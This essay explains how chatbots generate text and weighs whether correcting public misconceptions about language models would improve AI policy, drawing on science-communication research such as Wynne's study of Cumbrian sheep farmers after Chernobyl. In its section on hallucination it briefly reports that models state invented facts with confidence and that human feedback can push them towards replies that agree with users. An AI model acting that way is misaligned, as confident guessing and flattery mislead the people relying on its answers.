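# How public misconceptions about what language models understand shape AI policy debates

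## How language models work, and three questions about understanding

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that developers have trained further to behave as assistants. Since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, legislators have argued over how to regulate these systems, and the public has argued over how far to trust them. Both arguments depend on beliefs about whether the models look up their answers, whether they understand anything, and whether anyone knows how they work. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) cite computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's warning that metaphors of the model as a mind affect how people write and apply the law.

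Some of these beliefs are false, and scholars disagree about how much that matters. Some think public ignorance distorts policy and that teaching would correct this. Others think people judge AI by their values and their trust in the institutions behind it, so technical knowledge changes little. Still others think the errors that matter are those of companies, researchers and lawmakers. To test any of these views, we first have to decide what counts as an error, which takes some knowledge of how a chatbot produces its text.

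### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Australia?" into a chatbot with web search switched off. A small program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The cuts need not follow grammar. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Developers fix the vocabulary of possible tokens before training starts, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the vocabulary's usual size at between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens.

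The model then converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. A mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's numbers, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "deposited money at the". Finally, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Say the reply so far reads "The capital of Australia is". The figures below are made up, and they pretend that only three tokens have any chance at all. (The pattern follows *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), where the candidates are Berlin, Bonn and, a long way behind, Paris.)

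| Next token (invented figures) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 96.2% | 80% | 59.4% |
| Sydney | 3.4% | 15% | 25.7% |
| Melbourne | 0.4% | 5% | 14.9% |

The column for temperature 1 shows the probabilities as the model computes them. The software around the model then draws one token at random in proportion to its probability. Temperature is a setting that adjusts the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A higher temperature makes the output more varied and less predictable. At temperature 1, this imaginary chatbot would answer "Canberra" four times in five and "Sydney" about one time in seven, in the same tone. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymaking,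 gives this draw as the reason the same input can produce different outputs.

The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For three tokens, it is P(x1) × P(x2 given x1) × P(x3 given x1 and x2). No separate step compares the reply with the facts, so any accuracy must come from the probabilities, which come from training.

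### What training does

In pretraining, the longest stage, the model runs through an enormous collection of text. Dolma, a collection published in full, holds three trillion tokens, and Barolo reports that 85.3% of it comes from a general crawl of the web. At each position, the training program hides the next token, has the model assign its probabilities, and calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token had 80%, the penalty is about 0.22; if it had 5%, the penalty is about 3. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that govern its arithmetic, to make the penalty smaller, without anyone writing a rule about Australia.

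The result is a base model, which only continues text. If a user types an instruction, it may well respond with further instructions, since lists of instructions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it again on examples of requests with good replies. For InstructGPT, an early assistant, people wrote roughly 13,000 of these. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several replies to the same request, developers train a second model to predict the rankings, and the training program adjusts the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that these later stages alter the same weights that carry the model's knowledge and skills, rather than putting a detachable filter over a neutral core.

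More recent models are also trained with rewards for correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic, and they write out intermediate steps before they reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes capability gains since January 2025 increasingly to training after the pretraining stage and to extra computing power when the models are used, rather than to larger models alone. It is therefore true, but increasingly incomplete, to say that a current assistant "was trained to predict the next word".

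### What the product adds

People talk to a product that a company has built around a language model. The product adds filters, stored notes about the user, tools such as web search or a calculator, and standing instructions that the user does not see. Engineers call the code that manages all this the harness, a term that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains by comparison with a horse's harness.

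What a chatbot remembers depends partly on the product built around the model. A user who mentions a peanut allergy on Monday does not change the model's weights, which stay fixed during use. The chatbot can take account of the allergy for the rest of that conversation because the remark is still in the text the model processes. In a new conversation on Friday, it can do so only if the product saved a note about the allergy and added it to the new text. The company may also keep the conversation and train a later model on it. Lin distinguishes these three places of storage (the weights, the current text and the product's own records) and argues that confusing them leads people to believe either that a chatbot learns from each user as they type or that it retains nothing.

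Web search works by the same sort of pasting. A model without tools, if asked about today's weather in Vienna, can only produce a plausible invention or a statement that it has no access to the weather. A model with tools can instead output a structured request that names a function and a place. The harness runs the request and adds the resulting data to the text, and the model continues predicting tokens from there. So a chatbot with web search retrieves documents but still generates every sentence of its answer. Its answer can be wrong because the search returned a bad page or because the model misreported what it retrieved.

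Such additions can greatly improve performance. Lin cites a test of up-to-date factual questions on which retrieval raised the accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, by between 32.6% and 49.0%. Lin also cites a genomics test on which a model connected to scientific databases scored 0.83, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. So a statement about what "language models" can do may be true of the bare model but not of the product that a law would cover.

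### Why chatbots state falsehoods

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation, which comes largely from inside OpenAI, has two parts. The mathematical part compares producing true statements with a task that looks easier, sorting statements into valid and invalid. The statements to be sorted are half true statements and half random errors, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which this method misclassifies statements, less some corrections that are small for facts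 like birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has little basis for sorting claims about them when the training text says little about the person. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors.

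Later training should correct this but does so only in part. The other part of the explanation is that most tests of models reward guessing. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is always more than "I don't know" earns. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined used this all-or-nothing scoring. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1−t) points for each error, which is nine points at a threshold of 90%. A guess is then worth p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds t.

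Human feedback may add to the problem, because the people who rank replies tend to prefer those that agree with them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives this explanation alongside the statistical one. It also describes a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including a refusal to answer. Kalai and colleagues use a different definition, under which a model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Whether hallucination is "inevitable" therefore depends on the definition. Under either one, web search reduces the problem but doesn't end it, because a search can fail to find the answer, and a test that rewards guessing still rewards it then.

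### Three questions under one word

None of this settles whether language models understand anything. Public debate about "understanding" covers at least three questions: whether a model understands language, whether it contains a world model, and whether its makers understand how it works.

Asking whether a model understands language means asking whether it grasps what words mean. The field "remains deeply divided" on this question, in the words of van Duijn and colleagues, and much of the division is over what should count as understanding. Keller and Eisenmann report a framework in which a machine may understand by one standard and not by another. A machine that behaves well enough and passes the tests understands on an ability-based account, but it may not on a model-based account, which requires suitable internal representations. Other scholars require contact with the world through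 senses and movement. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that these disputes often stem more from differing assumptions about the criteria than from disagreement over evidence. Better test scores will not end the disputes, both for this reason and because, according to *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), predictive success alone does not reveal understanding.

People often argue that language models cannot understand because they only predict the next token. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple training goal does not imply simple processing. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. These replies refute the argument, but a model might still lack understanding for some other reason, such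 as having no contact with the things its words refer to.

A world model is an internal representation that tracks how some part of the world is arranged or changes, beyond surface patterns in text. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense from a strong one. The weak sense requires only that researchers can decode the state of the world from the numbers inside the model while it runs. The strong sense also requires the representation to be coherent, help produce the output, and hold up in new situations. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn (2026) calls understanding language and understanding the wider world "genuinely different questions" that need different kinds of evidence, and blames part of the confusion in the debate on treating them as the same question.

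The question about the makers is how well they understand their own models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that outsiders are often alarmed to learn how little developers know about why a model chooses one word over another. He borrows a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, but they don't design the mechanisms that result. They can inspect every number in a model, but a single artificial neuron seldom stands for a single idea. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which mostly mean nothing until they combine. Interpretability research tries to work out what the combinations represent and do. Engineers know how the hardware and the general method work, but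 nobody knows most of the detail, so a legislator who hears only that "the engineers know exactly how it works" or only that "nobody knows how it works" has been misled.

The three questions can have different answers. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and then recovered the position on the board from the model's internal numbers. This is good evidence that the model has a world model, though of a very small world, and it has never processed a sentence of English. The makers of a pocket calculator understand it completely, but few people would say that it understands arithmetic. Lin says that language models have rich internal representations but not human-like understanding. Amodei says that developers do not understand the workings of their models, yet he describes those workings as cognitive.

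Some experts tie the questions together, but they need an extra premise to do so. *Beyond World Models* (2025) collects examples. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, took Othello-GPT as compelling evidence that language models build models of the world, and was comfortable saying on that basis that they understand the world to some extent. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, suggested in 2022 that the ability to learn world models may be what current systems lack. Both treat building a world model as the way a system comes to understand. Someone who thinks that words get their meaning from bodily experience could accept every result about Othello and still reject Ng's conclusion.

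### False, contested and evaluative beliefs

A misconception is a belief that contradicts something established about how models work. A contested belief is one that informed researchers disagree about. A value judgement is a claim about what people ought to do or care about, and facts about models alone cannot refute it.

| Belief | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer is a stored text | False | Models generate sequences that appear nowhere in their training data |
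| Programmers wrote the rules behind each answer | False | Training sets the weights |
| A chatbot's weights change as a user talks to it | False | Weights stay fixed during ordinary use |
| Language models understand language | Contested | Researchers disagree about the criteria and the evidence |
| Language models contain a world model | Contested | The answer varies with the sense of the term and with the domain |
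| Society should slow the development of AI | Value judgement | It weighs risks, benefits and who should bear them |

The belief that chatbots only copy stored texts is false. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts neural networks with an older method that estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in a body of text. A neural network learns a function that also gives probabilities for sequences absent from its training data. But it is also false that chatbots never copy. Models can reproduce famous passages and boilerplate word for word, and Lin treats copying as something to check in each output. Neither option is correct, then, when a survey question or statute offers only "it copies" and "it creates".

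Contested beliefs are harder to label, partly because experts label them differently. Barolo tells researchers that models have not understood a single word of their training text "in the way we understand this sentence". Without that qualification, the sentence would assert one side of an unresolved dispute. Lin's taxonomy of misconceptions, which is aimed at institutions as much as at the public, classifies both "they think like humans" and "they understand nothing" as errors. It seems safer to judge the reasons separately from the conclusion. A person who says that chatbots cannot understand because they only predict words holds a contested belief because of a bad argument. A questionnaire that marks the belief itself as wrong measures whether respondents agree with the questionnaire's writer.

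Value judgements usually come with factual claims. Someone who wants AI slowed may think that it will soon be dangerous, or that a slowdown is feasible, and evidence bears on both. But people can agree on the facts and still disagree. Amodei and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor both understand how language models work, but they differ on how much people need to know about a system's internals. Amodei finds it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be ignorant of how very powerful systems work, and wants far more interpretability research, although he thinks it too early for a law to require such inspections. Kapoor, in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, agrees that the research has value but warns against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding its internals. He would judge a system by whether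 it performs reliably under real conditions, as people judge most other technologies.

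## The deficit model and the case for educating the public

A language model does not look up its answers, but many people think it does. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, and 45% of them said that a chatbot answering a question is looking up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it is guessing which words should come next. Mishra (2026) analysed the data in *How do people think AI works?* and worries that people who think the answers come from a database will trust them more than they should. Regular chatbot users did no better than everyone else, so practice alone does not seem to correct the belief, and teaching is the obvious remedy.

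Scholars of science communication call the reasoning behind this remedy the deficit model. It holds that public doubt or error about science comes from missing knowledge, and that teaching corrects it. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traces the name to a 1988 draft paper by Brian Wynne, a critic of the idea. Many descriptions of the model therefore come from people who reject it. Its defenders would say that citizens have to choose between competing claims about technologies they did not build, and will choose better if they know roughly what those technologies do, so the people who know should explain. Nerlich quotes one defender, David Dickson, who thinks that science journalists covering a controversy have a duty to make sure that public positions rest on current scientific knowledge.

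### The Royal Society and the science quiz

The case for educating the public owes much to the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985). Miller, Bauer and colleagues recall in *The Public Understanding of Science – a generation on* that British scientists felt under attack in those years. The Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, asked a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer to review how well the public understood science and how to improve that understanding. The group argued that better understanding would make industry more competitive, improve public decisions, and help people make private decisions about diet, smoking or vaccines.

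Bodmer's group also described how ignorance might distort a judgement. It observed that people want new drugs, medical isotopes and treatment for infertility, but oppose the animal experiments, nuclear reactors and embryo research that make these possible. They also demand absolute safety from nuclear power stations while accepting much lower standards on the road. The group partly blamed missing knowledge: people did not see how the end depended on the means, or they thought that engineers could abolish risk. It accepted that society might still decide that an end did not justify the means. It was harsher on the House of Commons, saying that its debates in early 1985 on fluoridation, in vitro fertilisation and radioactive waste showed a serious lack of understanding.

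The evidence for all this was thin. Nearly all the published surveys had asked about attitudes rather than understanding, and almost everyone who submitted evidence worked in science and thought the public understood too little of it. The group therefore asked for research into how to measure understanding, and whether people who understand more science use that knowledge when they make decisions.

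American researchers had surveyed public views of science since 1957, and in 1988 Jon D. Miller, an American, and a British team under John Durant produced a set of short factual questions that became the standard quiz. According to Jane Gregory's review of British policy for SciDev.Net, over a third of people in Britain that year believed that the Sun circles the Earth, 30% thought that humans had lived alongside dinosaurs, and 46% did not know whether DNA had to do with stars, rocks, computers or living things. Durant, Evans and Thomas (1989) reported in *The public understanding of science* that the same public claimed to be more interested in science than in sport. To many scientists, this looked like a deficit that the public would be glad to have filled.

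Researchers have since given versions of the quiz to people in dozens of countries, and newspapers have enjoyed reporting the results, especially the one about the Sun. Bauer (2008), in *Survey research and the public understanding of science*, warns that a single item means little and that some official answers are less certain than they look. Physicists may object, for instance, that whether electrons are smaller than atoms depends on the circumstances. More than 500 scientists took the quiz for *Science and the public* and found the questions problematic, particularly those in their own fields. Gregory recalls that conference delegates struggled when a researcher showed them the quiz and challenged them to think of any democratic, practical or cultural reason for knowing the answers.

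### Three claims in one model

The deficit model claims that the public lacks knowledge, that this lack causes mistaken attitudes, and that teaching changes those attitudes. Each claim needs different evidence. A survey can show that people lack knowledge. To show that ignorance causes an attitude, researchers need at least a correlation that holds after controlling for factors such as age and education, and preferably an experiment. To show that teaching works, they have to teach some people and compare their attitudes with those of people they didn't teach. Even if ignorance caused an attitude, teaching may not change it, because people can keep an attitude after they learn more.

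Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?*, distinguish two supposed deficits. Until the mid-1980s, they say, researchers worried mainly that the public knew too little science. After 1985, researchers worried that the public did not like science enough, and their working assumption became "the more you know, the more you love it".

Bauer says the Royal Society famously assumed this, but Nerlich went back to the report expecting to find the assumption and could not. The report gives some support to both readings. Bodmer's group wrote that understanding would improve public decisions, "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made", and that it would not automatically produce a consensus. But the group also noticed that well-informed Americans were keener than others on funding basic research, and concluded that people needed to hear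 how much technology depends on it. In the 1982 survey behind that remark, 49% of the most interested and knowledgeable fifth of Americans wanted more federal spending on general research as a priority, compared with 25% of the least attentive three-fifths. These groups differed in interest as well as knowledge, so we cannot tell from the gap which of the two mattered.

### How closely knowledge and attitudes go together

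*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) provides better evidence on the link between knowledge and attitudes. The researchers pooled 193 national samples from 40 countries, covering 1989 to 2004. They used the raw data because published studies tend to over-represent striking results. For each sample, they calculated one or more attitude scores and a knowledge score based on quiz items, then estimated how well knowledge predicted attitude after adjusting for age, sex and education. They combined the resulting 499 estimates in a model that accounted for similarities between estimates from the same survey or country.

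The average coefficient was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For general knowledge and general attitudes to science, it was 0.14. This means that a person one standard deviation above average in knowledge, or better informed than about 84% of people, is on average 0.14 standard deviations more favourable to science. If we treat this figure as a plain correlation, knowledge accounts for about 2% of the variation in attitudes and is a weak predictor of any one person's view. Of every 100 people in the better-informed half of the population, about 54 would also be in the more favourable half, compared with 50 by chance.

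The relationship also varies with the subject. Adding up the coefficients that Allum and colleagues published gives these predictions:

| Knowledge of | Attitude to | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | Science in general | 0.14 |
| Science in general | Nuclear power | 0.12 |
| Science in general | Genetically modified food | 0.03 |
| Science in general | Environmental science | −0.03 |
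| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | 0.07 |

Allum and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the technology in question matters most. Their figures partly support this. Knowledge of biology predicts views on genetically modified food about twice as strongly as general science knowledge does, but it still predicts them poorly. If AI is similar, scores on a general science quiz will predict attitudes to chatbots poorly, and scores on a quiz about chatbots may predict them somewhat better.

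They call the relationship "shallow but broad". Differences between countries explained only about 10% of the variation in the estimates, and the year of the survey made no difference. When the team added 200 hypothetical results of zero, the average fell only to 0.05. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, later found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries.

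None of this shows that knowledge causes the attitudes, and Allum and colleagues avoid claiming that it does. People who like science may read more about it. On the other hand, the quiz measures knowledge crudely, which usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Raising students' knowledge by a full standard deviation would be an exceptional result for a course. Even if the whole association were causal, that gain would improve their attitudes toward science by only about a seventh of a standard deviation, which offers little hope of winning the public over with facts.

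### From a false belief to a bad rule

Advocates of AI education can argue that particular false beliefs lead to particular mistakes, without relying on a general fondness for science. For example, a legislator who thinks that a chatbot looks up stored facts could misjudge a case in which a chatbot with no search tool falsely tells a user that a local doctor has lost her licence.

The legislator's first mistake will be to treat the error as a false record in a database, which gives the same answer every time until somebody corrects it. She will expect a single test to show whether the problem persists. But a chatbot draws its words at random from a set of probabilities, so it may make the damaging claim about the doctor in one conversation and describe her correctly in the next. There may be no false record anywhere, because the model may have produced the claim when its training text contained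 almost nothing about the doctor.

If the legislator believes the chatbot is fetching records, whoever wrote the record seems liable, and the company seems more like a library. The legislator might then write a law that has the doctor sue the original author instead of the company. But if the model composed the sentence, there is no original author, and the doctor would have nobody to sue under that law.

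She will also misjudge which rules a company can obey. A company that keeps a database can reasonably be required to delete a false entry within two days, but a language model has no such entry to delete. The company can filter the output, connect the model to a search tool or train it further, but any of these may miss some versions of the falsehood or block some true statements. It might comply by having the chatbot refuse to discuss the doctor, which is not what the legislator wanted. Like the people in 1985 who demanded nuclear power without any risk, she has a reasonable aim but is wrong about what engineers can deliver.

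Someone who has learned only the slogan that chatbots "just predict words" might conclude that no law could make a company show its sources. But a chatbot with web search can link to the pages it retrieves. To judge such a law, people need to know the difference between the model and the product.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on several steps. The legislator must hold the false belief, rely on it when she drafts, hear no correction from her advisers, and persuade her colleagues. If each step happened half the time (an invented figure), one false belief in sixteen would become law. A voter's belief must also change a vote or a campaign and then reach a legislator, so the case for teaching officials is stronger than the case for teaching everybody. Lin finds confusions in publishers' policies on AI, which is some evidence that they do get into written rules.

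Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a 911 emergency centre in Ohio that bought software to translate text messages, advertised as supporting 55 languages. Court and colleagues visited in September 2025 with an Arabic speaker and a Nepali speaker, and both had trouble with the software. It handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters. A person texting for help is not told that a machine is translating and cannot see the translation. Court and colleagues blame such purchases partly on common misconceptions, such as the belief that a system that supports a language supports it well, or that a high test score means the system no longer makes critical errors.

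The case fits the argument imperfectly. Court and colleagues could not measure the service's errors, because too few people had used it, and they could not confirm what kind of model it runs on. The staff mostly lacked information about this particular product, because the supplier had given them no evaluation data. A lesson on language models might have prompted them to ask for that data, but it could not have replaced it. Court and colleagues themselves think it "both unethical and impractical" to leave the responsibility with the consumer.

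They still want researchers to do far more public teaching. They see an "AI literacy crisis at nearly every level of the adoption chain", and say that regulators and legislators often lack AI literacy too and hear mainly from a few powerful companies. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) cites research in which people without basic AI literacy found it harder to engage critically with language models. In *Science for society* (2026), the Royal Society now favours dialogue over one-way instruction, but its first recommendation is still that governments should teach all young people how scientists produce knowledge, so that they can "evaluate evidence, identify trustworthy sources" and use data with confidence.

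### Must informed people agree with the experts?

Critics object that the deficit model assumes people will want what the experts want once they know what the experts know. Researchers have sometimes built this assumption into their definitions of scientific literacy. Jon D. Miller's influential 1983 account included an appreciation of the benefits of science, which, as Bauer and colleagues point out, rules out a knowledgeable opponent by definition. Gregory, however, reports that people who know very little science tend to warm to it when they learn a bit more, but that further knowledge makes them more critical and their attitudes more polarised. She thinks explaining genetically modified crops is as likely to produce protest as support. Some people will also feel no need for lessons because they are already confident in their understanding. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science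 have self-confidence in their understanding* (Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues, 2023) found that such confidence is not always justified.

With AI, the experts' own interests complicate the deficit model. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be free to train models on copyrighted work without consent. Of the practitioners, 31% were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. The respondents were volunteers recruited largely through email lists and social media, so the percentages may not hold for either group at large. But the practitioners surely knew more about training, and Loakman and Lin suggest that they also had more to gain from it. Learning how pretraining works would give an illustrator who opposes this use of copyrighted work no obvious reason to support it.

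Defenders can reply that accuracy is worth having even if attitudes do not change. Bodmer's group had promised better decisions, not "right" ones. Bauer and colleagues add that knowledge affects the quality of an attitude more than its direction, and that people who base their opinions on knowledge, whether for or against, are harder to talk out of them. On this view, a small correlation between knowledge and approval does not weaken the case for education, because approval was not the goal. Allum and colleagues give the example of a survey item on whether science can repair the environment while people go on living much as they do now. Agreement counts as a favourable attitude, yet a well-informed person might well disagree. Similarly, someone who stops believing that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database should, if anything, trust those answers less.

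The reply defends a more modest version of the model, without the claim that education will settle arguments about AI. Defenders of this version still have to show that people use what they learn. Gregory gives examples on both sides. Publicity in Britain made the value of folic acid in pregnancy common knowledge, which she counts as a case where filling a deficit was useful. A survey in China found that people knew very well that smoking causes lung cancer, yet smoking was common there.

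The choice of facts to teach also matters. Mishra expects everyone to understand only that a chatbot generates text rather than retrieving it and can confidently produce nonsense, not how tokenization works. These facts would have met the challenge that Gregory's conference delegates could not, because someone who knows them has a reason to check a chatbot's medical advice before following it.

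## The contextual model and the case that trust and values matter more

Few patients can check a chatbot's medical advice themselves. They ask a doctor or look at a health service's website, so they have to decide whom to believe. Supporters of the contextual model think most public judgements about science involve this kind of decision. They hold that people judge science by their values, their experience and their knowledge of the institutions behind it, as well as by technical facts. A person who rejects an expert's claim may understand it fully and have good reasons not to rely on the expert.

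The idea grew out of British research in the years after the Royal Society's report. In *Public understanding of science*, the physicist John Ziman (1991) wrote that a shortfall in public understanding could not explain many of the results, because the importance of formal knowledge "depends vitally on a number of other factors". He admitted that the results did not yet fit a more elaborate model either.

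Brian Wynne, the critic whose draft gave the deficit model its name, supplied much of the missing theory. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne (1992) argued that people always judge scientific information together with their relationship to its source, who often wants them to do something. When people disregard science, he wrote, they may "not recognize it, or identify with it, morally speaking". He also warned against treating trust as something institutions can increase with better publicity, because it depends on how particular people and institutions have dealt with each other and on how people see themselves.

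### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

Wynne based this on interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on their hills. Scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks. The farmers could tolerate a ban of that length because few hill lambs are ready to sell before late August. After three weeks, the government made the ban indefinite but applied it to a smaller area. Within three months it had lifted the restrictions on all but about 150 of some 500 Cumbrian farms, but those 150 were still restricted when Wynne wrote his paper.

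The scientists had expected the caesium to wash into the soil and bind to it chemically, out of reach of plant roots, so the lambs would take it in only once. They had learned this from alkaline clay soils, but the Cumbrian hills have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile. Roots took it up, and the sheep were contaminated again when they ate the new grass. The scientists took up to two years to find their mistake.

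The farmers had not known the chemistry of peat either, but they knew sheep and hills. Officials advised them to keep the lambs on the cleaner valley grass until the caesium levels fell. Valley grass is scarce, and one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Another heard an official suggest straw as feed, but had never known a sheep that would even look at it. The scientists also fenced sheep into plots treated with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, to test whether it would help. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

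Following official advice could cost farmers money. The government let them sell contaminated sheep if they marked them, but the price of marked sheep collapsed. Scientists advised farmers to wait to sell because contamination levels would soon drop. The levels stayed high, and farmers who waited lost their compensation because they hadn't sold in time.

The farmers also watched the scientists at work. One farmer described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, then the tester measured them again and got the number down to three. The farmers live with uncertainty, so it did not shock them, but they objected that official statements left it out.

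The restricted farms are close to Sellafield, a nuclear complex once called Windscale, where a reactor caught fire in 1957 and the authorities kept much about the accident secret. Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from there. Scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart because caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137. Radiation from caesium-137 was about twice as intense as that from caesium-134 in fresh material from Chernobyl, but about ten times as intense in older material from Sellafield. They announced that the deposits had the Chernobyl "fingerprint". It was later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl, and the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

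When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted the fingerprint, many talked about the secrecy of 1957. The interviewers first thought the farmers had not answered the question, then realised that they disbelieved the present claim because of how the authorities had treated them thirty years earlier. Some farmers wrongly thought that none of the caesium came from Chernobyl. Others thought that some of it was there already, and they were right, although the experts who contradicted them had sounded certain.

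Many kept these doubts private, partly because they had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield. Wynne thinks an efficient attitude survey might have recorded them as "don't knows". He also thinks officials mistake a small shift in mixed feelings for a sudden, irrational change of mind when such people finally protest.

In *Woolly thinking in the field* (Times Higher Education), the biologist Lewis Wolpert reviewed a later book containing Wynne's study. He accepted that the advice rested on a false model and that the scientists had ignored the farmers, but questioned what the talk of social identities added. Wynne and his co-editor Alan Irwin replied in *Lessons at the sharp end* (Times Higher Education, 1996) that scientists' understanding of the public matters at least as much as the public's understanding of science.

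Wolpert has a point. Bad predictions might explain most of the lost trust, and interviews cannot separate their effect from that of arrogance, since the same experts were both wrong and arrogant. The case also suits the contextual model unusually well because the experts were wrong. The model would be less convincing in a case where people distrusted correct advice. But it is hard to blame the farmers' distrust on ignorance of science, since a farmer with full marks on the standard quiz would have had the same reasons for it.

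### Two kinds of knowledge in one equation

Wynne used interviews, while defenders of the deficit model mostly used surveys. Bauer and colleagues complain that the argument about the public became tied to an argument about methods, so that anyone who ran a survey seemed to endorse the deficit model. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, rejected this division and tested both models on data from the 1996 British Social Attitudes Survey.

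Sturgis and Allum measured scientific knowledge with true-or-false items like those in the standard quiz. Contextualists had long said that such items miss what people know about how scientific institutions behave, which Wynne called the "body language" of science. To capture this in a survey, Sturgis and Allum used political knowledge as a proxy, because people who know how political institutions work should have a better idea of who controls and oversees science.

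The simplest equation for a test of this kind is:

attitude = a + b(technical knowledge) + c(institutional knowledge) + d(technical × institutional)

The number a is the attitude of someone who scores zero on both kinds of knowledge. The last term, an interaction, lets the effect of one kind of knowledge depend on the other.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Deficit model | Contextual model |
|---|---|---|---|
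| b | Effect of technical knowledge on someone who scores zero on institutional knowledge | Positive | No fixed prediction |
| c | Effect of institutional knowledge on someone who scores zero on technical knowledge | Zero | Usually not zero; the sign depends on how the institutions have behaved |
| d | Change in the effect of technical knowledge with each extra point of institutional knowledge | Zero | Not zero |

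Suppose that the attitude is trust in an AI company's safety claims, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that both knowledge scores run from 0 to 10. In this invented example, a is 40, b is 3, c is 1 and d is −0.5. Ana and Ben both score 2 on technical knowledge. Ana scores 2 on institutional knowledge, which covers the AI industry and its regulators, and Ben scores 8. Ana's trust is 40 + (3 × 2) + (1 × 2) − (0.5 × 2 × 2), which is 46. Ben's is 40 + 6 + 8 − 8, also 46. Both then take a course on language models that raises their technical score to 8.

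| | Trust before the course | Trust after the course | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (institutional score 2) | 46 | 58 | +12 |
| Ben (institutional score 8) | 46 | 40 | −6 |

Each added point of technical knowledge changes trust by 3 minus half the person's institutional score, which comes to +2 for Ana and −1 for Ben. Ben's trust fell, perhaps because the course taught him how easily a company can pick tests that its model will pass. If d were zero, as the deficit model predicts, the course would have raised both people's trust by 18 points. If d were positive, the course would have raised Ben's trust more than Ana's, perhaps because Ben knew that the regulator was competent.

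A researcher who ignored institutional knowledge would see only the average change, a rise of three points, and might conclude that technical knowledge hardly matters. The weak average correlation that Allum and colleagues found might conceal opposite effects like these. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* similarly criticizes studies of climate opinion that add up separate effects for ideology and trust in science. These studies assume, without checking, that trust works the same way in conservatives as in liberals.

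The table also shows a weakness in the contextual model. The model does not predict whether c and d will be positive or negative, so it is harder to refute than its rival. To make a firm prediction, its supporters would have to say before the survey how trustworthy the institutions in question are.

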